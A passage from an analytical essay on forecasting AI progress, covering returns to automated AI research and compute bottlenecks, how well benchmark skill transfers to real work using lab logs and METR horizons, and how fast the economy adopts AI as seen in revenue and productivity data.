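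Better data on research compute would help here. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They took that ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that, in the same year, OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. Some of the difference may come from definitions, but OpenAI could provide the actual figure. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on Whitfill and Wu's estimates, but a change in the ratio over the years could badly distort them, and only the labs know whether it changed.

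### How fast ideas get harder to find

Even with unlimited compute for experiments, AI progress would eventually slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Labs can make each improvement only once, and they have already made some easy ones, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

Economists summarise this with the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If efficiency quadruples, for example, the returns are 2. Suppose AI does all the research and a doubling of efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if the returns are above 1, and more time if they are below 1.

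*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with earlier ones, including one by Erdil and two colleagues based on computer chess and one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden based on computer vision. The last column below applies the simplified assumptions in the previous paragraph.

| Estimate | Based on | Returns | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
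|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 4% shorter |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 11% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 13% shorter |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 28% shorter |

If the first doubling took six months, the fifth would take nearly 11 months with returns of 0.83 but less than two months with returns of 1.89. Most of the estimates have error ranges that include 1, so they do not establish whether progress would speed up or slow down. However, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which implies returns above 1 and so a speed-up.

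These figures are less favourable to an explosion if compute limits experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas formula, a lab that adds labour but no compute gets only part of the benefit of adding both. Ho and Whitfill give compute a two-thirds share, so they divide their returns by three, which puts all of them below 1. Cotra weights labour and compute equally, which means dividing by two, and even the highest figure in the table falls to 0.95. On these assumptions, the loop would gradually fade if the lab's compute stopped growing.

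But Ho and Whitfill do not trust the estimates enough to conclude that. They measured research effort partly by counting papers in each field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. Including slower-growing academic research might raise the estimated returns. The estimates also treat better AI as more researchers, although a smarter researcher may find ideas that no number of weaker ones would.

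Tadepalli's model deals with part of this problem by separating two kinds of improvement. AI can come to handle a larger share of research tasks, or it can do more work per unit of compute on tasks it already handles. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because if only the share rises, the lab has to spread the same compute over more tasks, and if only the work per unit rises, progress has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks.

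On recent trends, the share of tasks only people can do is shrinking more than three times as fast as the model requires. Work per unit of compute is growing barely fast enough, at 1.07 times the required rate, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli doesn't consider this figure a probability, and it would probably be too high as one because the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

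The simulation is more useful for showing which data would help. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli estimated this rate mainly from the falling price of achieving a fixed score on a science test with open-weight models. A lab could measure it directly by comparing how much compute its successive models need for the same work.

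Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar crux by a simpler calculation. In their data, raising a model's ECI score by one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If returns to research are 1, a lab gets 15% more efficiency from 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains itself if each additional ECI point makes research at least 15% more productive.

They compare this with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even if AI went from no help to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March over those 16 points, the uplift grew by only 9% per point. The real figure is probably lower, because staff may have exaggerated and because labour is only one part of research. With Cotra's equal weights, a fourfold labour uplift doubles research output, which is about 4% per point.

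But the 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research effort only tripled, the threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% figure. Research effort may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Only OpenAI knows how much compute that was and what share of research spending it represented.

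### Arguments about bottlenecks

Another reason Erdil and others doubt a software-only explosion is that a lab may need large training runs to find the best ideas. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports research suggesting that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. If so, an automated researcher with little compute would find mostly minor improvements.

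Some improvements may also work only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. Under this formula, if a lab stopped making its training runs larger, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however many ideas its AI produced. Past efficiency gains would then be a poor guide to what automated research could do without larger training runs, since labs made those gains while rapidly increasing their training compute.

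Uneven automation could produce a brief burst of progress that looks like the start of an explosion. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing but can't improve the other, the run becomes about twice as efficient and then stops improving. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They think AI will help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and least with designing new architectures.

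Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was. Davidson notes that METR was not confident in its finding, and he changed his view of compute bottlenecks only slightly.

Another argument against a low σ is that labs keep buying compute. The compute available for AI experiments has grown enormously since the early 2010s, while the number of researchers has grown much less. With σ = 0.5, labour should by now be such a severe bottleneck that more compute would hardly help. Defenders of a low σ can answer that the number of experiments near frontier size is what matters, and that it has changed much less because frontier models have grown too. Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate relies on this assumption,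 so the dispute again depends on how large an experiment has to be.

Better researchers might also need fewer large experiments. If results from runs a thousandth the size of a frontier training run carry over reliably, a lab can test a thousand ideas with the compute needed for one full-sized run. AI could help by choosing experiments more carefully and predicting the results of large runs from smaller ones. This presumably has a limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

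A real lab's compute is also not fixed. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This loop is slower than the software loop and depends on the supply of chips and electricity, but it could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop alone would fade.

### Evidence that fits both forecasts

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automated AI research with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some from leading AI companies. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off much earlier. The workshop concluded that new data might not settle the disagreement, and that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out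 in advance.

Each side can explain evidence that seems to favour the other. When models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software tools and predict a quick improvement. Similarly, if AI automates more research tasks each month, one person could see a growing feedback loop. Another could reply that these tasks are the easiest to specify and check, so automating them only gets the lab sooner to the tasks AI can't do.

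Toner and colleagues describe several paths that might begin the same way. If AI automates everything, progress could explode, or AI could find too few improvements to keep it accelerating. Some tasks could resist automation and hold back the rest. Progress could also be very fast while people keep discovering new kinds of work that only they can do. A lab that has not yet hit a bottleneck cannot easily tell whether one lies ahead.

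Tests of AI's research skills may give little warning of full automation. Setting a lab's research direction is probably among the last tasks AI will learn, so there may be little data on it until shortly before then. Toner and colleagues suggest watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments and then to proposing them. They also suggest tracking whether people at the labs keep finding new kinds of work. Staff would be the first to notice a change in this, though routine metrics might not show it.

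The workshop's pessimism about data can be taken too far, since METR's later assessment changed several forecasts. But Davidson considers that assessment weaker evidence about what would happen after full automation, which was the harder part of the workshop's disagreement.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

A lab can learn something about the effects of a tenfold rise in labour before it happens, by cutting one team's compute for experiments to a tenth of the usual amount while keeping its people and AI tools the same. In the formulas above, the effect of a shortage depends on the ratio of labour to compute, and this team would have the same ratio as a future lab with ten times the labour. Its output would fall to 32% of normal if σ = 1 and to 18% if σ = 0.5. Halving the compute would be much less informative because the two results would be closer together, at 71% and 67%.

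Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well, and point out that varying the amount of AI labour would be cheaper than moving people between teams. A lab could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still. Their answers would be as open to wishful thinking as those in other staff surveys, but a lab could collect them within days.

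A lab could test a different part of the loop by restricting access to AI. For a few months, some randomly chosen teams would use the lab's previous model, rather than no AI at all, while the others used the new one. If the two models were 5 ECI points apart, the teams with the new model would produce about twice as much research as the others at Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point, and about 1.5 times as much at 9% per point. A trial with enough teams might tell these two results apart.

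Labs could also train models of several sizes with and without each new method. If methods discovered in small runs usually work as well in large ones, compute for experiments is less of a bottleneck. Labs probably have many such results already. Outsiders could do the small runs but could rarely afford the largest. A related experiment would test each pairing of old and new algorithms with old and new training data. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most past gains turned out to come from better data.

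All of these experiments would have flaws. A team with little compute could borrow results from colleagues with plenty, and it might take months to find out whether a promising idea improved a frontier model. Today's researchers and AI may also be worse at coping with scarce compute than future AI will be. The benefit of each additional ECI point seems to be rising, so a lab would have to repeat the trial with every major new model.

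## Whether skill on tests carries over to open-ended work

The scores that labs and forecasters use to track AI progress come mostly from well-specified tasks, but much of the work forecasters expect AI to take over is not well specified. If skill on tests carries over to that work, benchmark trends are a reasonable guide to when AI could do a researcher's whole job, and later most office jobs. If it carries over poorly, models could pass every test and still need human help for years.

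### How a test differs from a job

SWE-bench, a standard programming test, gives a model an open-source codebase and a real bug report. The model writes a fix, and the project's own tests check whether it works. According to Anthropic, models' scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years.

An engineer at a company might instead hear that customers find the monthly report slow. Nobody has said how fast it should be, and perhaps the customers want a shorter report. No program can grade the result. The engineer also knows things nobody wrote down, such as why a colleague gave up on the obvious fix last year. A bad change to a live system can lose data or customers, whereas a failed attempt at SWE-bench has almost no consequences.

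Skills are harder to train, as well as to measure, without an automatic grader. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, RL is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Benchmarks therefore tend to contain the kinds of task that labs find easiest to train on.

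Making the tasks longer doesn't remove this problem. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks that take human experts 57 hours on average, including 19 from finance, education, healthcare and law. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and can submit drafts to a hidden judge, receive scores or criticism, and try again. The average score across all tasks rose so regularly that the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point out of 100. But few employees can get a reliable assessment of their work whenever they ask.

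In November 2026, METR added some tasks that require more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks can't represent all open-ended work, but designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the models' failure at it is relevant to forecasts of an automated researcher.

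### Tasks that researchers delegate

Lab logs record how agents do on work that nobody designed as a test. In November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its coding agents completed research tasks without human help. The hours below are estimates of how long a person would need to do the tasks.

| Research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

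Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The 25% matters more for predicting when AI could do a researcher's whole job, because the weakest skills determine how many people a lab still needs. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

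An agent can be useful under supervision and still fail at most of the same tasks alone, so these results don't contradict OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

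At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days.

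The two companies' levels are not comparable, because OpenAI grouped tasks by length and Anthropic grouped them by how open-ended they were. But both report large improvements on real work, which would be surprising if models had only become better at tests.

The figures have three weaknesses, and the labs could reduce all of them.

For grading, OpenAI used an AI classifier, and Anthropic asked Claude whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections. A session log can show that a user accepted the work, but not that the user found a serious mistake weeks later. Human experts could check a random sample of the work after a few months.

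Some outcomes were also too unclear to grade, and in September OpenAI left these out. Suppose it did the same in November, and that 30 of every 100 tasks were unclear. A 46% success rate on the other 70 would mean 32 known successes, and the true total could be from 32 to 62. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, so leaving them out makes the sample more like a benchmark. OpenAI could at least publish the number of unclear outcomes.

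Finally, staff choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change. Suppose agents complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If easy tasks grew from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegated, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cautions that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. But the mix may well have shifted toward harder tasks, because OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. In that case, the rise to 46% understates how much the agents improved. Giving October's agents the tasks that researchers delegated in March would show which effect was larger.

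### Judgement about what to do next

Even the most open-ended tasks in these logs usually begin with a person deciding that something needs doing. Anthropic's study of research sessions comes closer to testing whether Claude can make that decision. Claude's suggestion won 64% of the comparisons when the researcher had gone off course, but only about 20% when the researcher had chosen well.

Together, these results show that Claude was far from replacing the researcher's judgement. If the same rates held for all decisions, Claude's choices would win most comparisons only if researchers went off course in more than 68% of their decisions. Claude could be valuable as a second opinion even if researchers went off course much less often, provided they can tell when to follow its advice.

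Claude did much better on a research project with a clear score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, and closed 97% of the gap, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power.

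However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The contrast with METR's evaluation-design task suggests that agents can do original research when they have a number to improve, but struggle when they must decide what is worth measuring. The two tests used different problems and probably different models, so this explanation is tentative. A lab could test it by giving agents the same research problem with and without a scoring rule.

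### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Many people use METR's time horizons to forecast how AI will affect jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that posts sharing the chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside the labs contradicts such forecasts.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. Naam also used the same models' ECI scores to estimate the length they would reach on METR's tests. The estimated length on METR's tests was 33 times the internal estimate for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The task lengths in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times the internal estimate for either company.

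Naam also estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the strongest model available on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes. If the 33-fold ratio is based on the same internal estimate, the benchmark horizon for OpenAI's own model was about 6.6 hours.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates supports the low internal figure. In October, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 0.85 for two-to-four-hour tasks and 0.54 for tasks twice as long. If the odds change by the same factor with every doubling of task length, the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure.

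The same calculation for March gives a different picture of progress.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose slowly between June and October. In these estimates, the 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the recent benchmark pace of every four months. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the trend to tasks much shorter than two hours.

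Naam's post also responds to three objections: ECI might not be the ideal measure, Anthropic might be far ahead, and some tasks might be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could not explain the 33-fold ratio, because Naam matched that ratio to OpenAI's own models. Such a lead might mean that agents do better on real work at Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for this.

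The objection to ECI is stronger. *General capability and capabilities generally* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how many times better one is than another. Converting an ECI score into hours therefore depends on a relationship fitted to past models, which may not hold for new ones. The 26.7-hour estimate is especially uncertain because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used for the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less.

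A more serious difficulty is that the two horizons measure different things. METR times its tasks using contractors who start with little background. The hours in OpenAI's logs are estimates of how long a task would take a researcher at OpenAI, who may already know the code. If a task would take that researcher one hour and a newcomer eight, its length would be one hour in OpenAI's data and eight hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's logs may also include tasks that no unaided agent could finish, for example because the request was confused or the agent lacked access to a file. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks.

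Impossible tasks could bring the measured 80% horizon of an extremely capable agent close to zero. If they make up 20% of the total, an agent that completes every other task will succeed on exactly 80%, and any mistake will bring it below that threshold.

An invented example shows how these differences could combine. Suppose the benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours is right for feasible tasks, and the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles, as they did between OpenAI's two groups of tasks in March. Suppose also that 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, and newcomers need eight times as long as OpenAI's researchers.

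| Measure | Benchmark, unadjusted | Benchmark, adjusted | Estimates from OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 6.6 hours | 12 minutes | About 12 minutes |
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 90% | 46% | 46% |
| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 82% | 31% | 35% |

So the benchmark and the logs could both be accurate, but this doesn't show that they are, because I chose the 15% and the factor of eight to fit the data. Impossible tasks alone would not explain the gap. Even if they made up 19% of the total, the benchmark would still predict about 73% success on two-to-four-hour tasks, compared with the 46% that OpenAI found. Most of the gap would have to come from background knowledge or from a real weakness in the agents.

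OpenAI could find out by asking outside contractors to do a sample of tasks that its researchers have already timed, and asking experts to mark the impossible ones. If the contractors took only twice as long as the researchers, Naam's case would be much stronger.

In either case, Naam would be right that forecasters who treat benchmark hours as hours of an experienced employee's time will expect too much of current models. If newcomers take eight times as long as experienced employees, an agent with a benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours can do work that would take an experienced employee about 50 minutes. These forecasters may still be right about how fast the models are improving.

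### Evidence from other kinds of work

Paid freelance projects can test whether the gains extend beyond AI research. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave agents real projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met it on about 21%.

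ShellBench, a test that the OpenClaw Foundation released in November 2026, includes more of the disorder of everyday office work. It gives agents short requests and workspaces full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even agents using the leading models failed to fully complete about four in ten of ShellBench's 100 tasks. A partly finished task may still save someone time, but only if they can quickly see what is missing.

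Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If each step succeeds 97% of the time and nobody catches mistakes, a 20-step job will succeed only 54% of the time. Agents that check their own work can do much better. Neither benchmarks nor lab logs cover every kind of skill. *EdgeBench* leaves out tasks whose difficulty is mainly visual, such as operating a graphical interface. A lab whose researchers work mostly with text and code might also have few such tasks in its logs, while an architect or a warehouse manager might face them every day.

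### A study in other occupations

How useful lab logs are depends on which job a forecast is about. A lab is the right place to observe an automated AI researcher, because the researchers it would replace work there. But a lab is an unusual workplace, so its logs are weaker evidence about most office jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's own agent, while use outside the company is lower and more uneven. OpenAI's staff can ask the people who built the agent for help, so other companies might get worse results from the same model, although labs may also give agents harder work.

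Labs also employ people outside research. In June 2026, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT as in November 2025, compared with more than 50 times for the median researcher. These figures measure volume, not success. OpenAI could estimate success on legal tasks with the same kind of classifier it uses for research. This would be an easy first look at another profession, although OpenAI's lawyers are unusually expert users of AI.

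A better study would take place at ordinary companies, on work such as insurance claims, contract review, hospital scheduling and purchasing. The study would randomly assign each new request to an employee without AI, an agent working alone, or an employee working with an agent. It would do this before anyone considered whether the task suited AI, so staff could not keep difficult work away from the agents. Experts who didn't know who had done the work would grade it, then check it again three months later for hidden mistakes. They would report unclear outcomes separately instead of dropping them.

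The study could also measure how much shared background matters. Half of the agents working alone would receive only the written request, while the other half could also read the team's files and past messages. If access made a large difference, companies could close much of the gap between tests and work by organising their information. If it made little difference, the models would have to improve.

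The researchers would need about 400 tasks in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% success. Paying people to do tasks just for a test is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. In the proposed study, companies would already be paying employees to handle the requests, so most of the extra cost would come from grading and from the agents' mistakes. Someone would have to review risky work before it reached a patient or customer, and the researchers would need to grade it before that review to see what the agent had done alone.

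Repeating the study with each major model would show how quickly success rises as ECI scores increase. If success rises about as fast in claims handling and purchasing as in AI research, a lab's logs would be an early indicator for those occupations too. If those occupations also started from a lower success rate, they would lag behind research by a delay that forecasters could estimate. If success keeps rising in research but hardly changes in the other occupations, even excellent data on automated research would be a poor basis for forecasting when AI can do most office work.

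## How fast the economy takes up AI

Even if AI could handle insurance claims as well as it handles research tasks, insurers would still have to buy it and change how they work. Forecasts of when AI will transform the economy depend heavily on how long this adoption takes, and a lab can observe only its early steps clearly.

### From a purchase to more output

An insurer that wants AI agents to settle claims for damaged cars first buys access to a model. Its engineers then connect the model to policy records, photographs and payment systems, which may be spread across several old databases. Managers decide which claims the agents may settle alone and what the claims handlers will do instead. Lawyers work out who pays if an agent wrongly refuses a claim, and a regulator may require a licensed person to approve each decision. The economy gains only when the insurer settles more claims, or settles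 the same number with less labour.

| Step | What the lab can observe |
|---|---|
| Purchase | The contract, the number of users and what they spend |
| Integration with the firm's data | How often the firm's software calls the model, but not the state of its records |
| Changed jobs and procedures | Some users' job titles and the tasks they bring to the model |
| Liability and licensing | The lab's own contract terms, and questions from the customer's lawyers |
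| Output | Almost nothing, unless the customer shares its accounts |

If an insurer's lawyers block an AI project, the lab may see only that usage has stopped growing. It would see the same thing if the insurer's databases were disorganized or its claims handlers disliked the system.

### What usage records show

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version it sells to large organisations. The amount of text ChatGPT produced for these customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it rose about fourfold, so those firms accounted for about half the total growth (a rise from 1 to 4, compared with 1 to 7 overall).

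Use also accelerated in early 2026 in every group of customers at once, regardless of when they had joined. If each firm's own learning set the pace, firms that joined at different times should have accelerated at different times. A more likely cause is something they all shared, such as better models or new features. This gives some support to the view that better AI will speed up adoption, although the study measured only how much firms used ChatGPT.

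Among US public companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. Customers had also invested more in research and in their own organisation before they bought the product. Chatterji and colleagues think such firms may be better at finding uses for AI and redesigning work around it. If so, growth among early customers may overstate how quickly other firms will adopt AI.

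Unlike most usage reports, the study linked some customers' usage records to their published financial results. Firms that used ChatGPT heavily tended to have higher revenue per employee. But the statistical tests used financial results from before the usage, so they can't show that AI raised revenue. The link was also weak after adjusting for firm size and other differences. OpenAI could not see employees' personal ChatGPT accounts or their use of rival products. Because the data ends in March 2026 and consists overwhelmingly of chat, it captures little of the later growth in agents.

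Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, also shows uneven uptake. By November 2025, the ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude's website, up from 23% in the previous report. According to PPC Land, a later edition drew on a million conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even at the same type of task with the same model. They may have learned to use it better, which would mean that some benefits arrive months after the purchase. But people who got poor results were probably also more likely to give up, leaving more successful users in the long-term group. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by following the same people from their first week.

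Usage records don't show what happens after a session ends. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June edition that it had been unable to see Claude's effects outside user sessions. In April it had launched a survey asking people how AI was changing their work.

### What the revenue figures show

Anthropic has had to publish its revenue because it plans to sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, and the half-year total implies $4.7 billion in the first. Quarterly growth therefore fell from 144% to 47%.

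More recent figures use run-rate revenue, which scales current sales up to a full year. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic annualises 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions. The result is neither audited revenue nor a forecast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives earlier run rates of $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May.

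These figures help answer a question Todd raised in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Todd wondered whether Anthropic would keep its faster pace after catching up or slow to OpenAI's. From late May to the end of October, Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew at an annualized rate of about 3.7-fold, which looks like a slowdown to OpenAI's old rate.

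The slowdown may be temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to stronger competition and unpopular Claude models, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. A customer who switches from Claude to a rival reduces Anthropic's sales without slowing AI's spread through the economy, so a forecaster needs revenue figures from all the large developers. Even those figures may not be comparable, because when a cloud company sells access to a model, one developer may count everything the customer pays while another counts only its own share.

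Much of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. The company reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, counting those who left as spending nothing. If that figure covered all customers, their added spending would account for roughly three-quarters of the twelvefold rise in revenue.

Spending is also concentrated. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who spent at least $100,000 over 12 months supplied 74%, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Revenue could therefore grow fast while little changes at most firms. If some of the largest customers build Claude into products they sell to others, Anthropic may not know which industries the final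 users work in.

A lab has useful data that a share prospectus leaves out, such as last week's sales, how many pilot projects became permanent and which industries are cancelling. It would probably notice a surge or slump in adoption a few months before outsiders.

### Why more tokens need not mean more output

Todd considers revenue the hardest benchmark to game, since companies are unlikely to keep paying for something useless. Competition from free models should also push prices below what AI is worth to its users. These are good reasons to think customers value AI, but they don't show how much more the economy is producing.

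Counts of tokens, the pieces of text that labs charge for, are a worse guide to AI uptake than revenue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes that the tokenizer in recent Claude models produces about 30% more tokens for the same text. Token sales could therefore rise by 30% while customers did the same work. Agents make token counts less reliable still, because they use many tokens to plan, check and retry, and some of what they write goes unread.

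*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August, the agents employees worked with interactively were running for six hours for every hour that employees worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical employees half of their working week. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

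The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. The same employees also produced more after they started using new AI tools. But demand for Claude was growing enormously at the time, so each salesperson would probably have closed more sales even without the tools. A company with flat sales would be a better test.

Economic statistics treat most business spending on AI as a cost. Suppose a bank pays a lab $10 million for tokens but provides the same services to its customers at the same prices. The lab's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP) rises by $10 million, the bank's falls by $10 million, and GDP stays the same. If the tokens instead help the bank's staff provide an extra $30 million of services to households, GDP rises by $30 million. The lab receives $10 million in both cases, so it can't use its own accounts to tell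 which one happened.

### Productivity, investment and jobs

Official statistics measure output across the whole economy, but they are slow and noisy. US output per hour grew 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) uses the same statistics, but its 3.6% is the growth in a single quarter expressed as an annual rate. Output per hour rose about 0.9% in that quarter, so growth in the three quarters before it must have averaged only about 1.6% a year. In manufacturing, the annual rate for the latest quarter was 0.3%.

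For comparison, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated early in 2026 that productivity had grown by an average of 2.2% a year over the current business cycle, which began in late 2019. Growth in the past year was therefore no faster than the average for a period that began three years before ChatGPT was released.

This doesn't prove that AI has had no effect. Suppose AI saves a fifth of workers 5% of their time, and they use that time productively. Output per hour would rise by about 1%, or half a percentage point a year if the change took two years. A growth rate of 2.1% could then include half a point from AI, or could equally be due entirely to other causes. Revisions make small effects even harder to find. The bureau's estimate for the business cycle had been 2.0% until it added another quarter and reduced its figures for hours worked. An effect of several percentage points a year would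 be hard to miss, though, and the figures so far don't show one.

AI can raise GDP before anyone uses it, because statisticians count a data centre as investment while a company is building it. Suppose a company spends $40 billion on a US data centre in one year, including $25 billion on imported chips. Statisticians subtract the imports because they were produced in other countries, so the project adds $15 billion to US GDP that year, even if no customer has used the data centre yet. If the company repeats this spending the next year, it again adds $15 billion to GDP but contributes nothing to GDP growth.

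Strong GDP growth during a building boom can come from building AI infrastructure, so it isn't evidence that using AI has made ordinary firms more productive. Labs can help separate the two because they know roughly how much computing power serves paying customers and how much they have ordered for later. Anthropic alone has agreed to pay about $70.7 billion in the year after September 2026, nearly all of it for computing capacity and related infrastructure.

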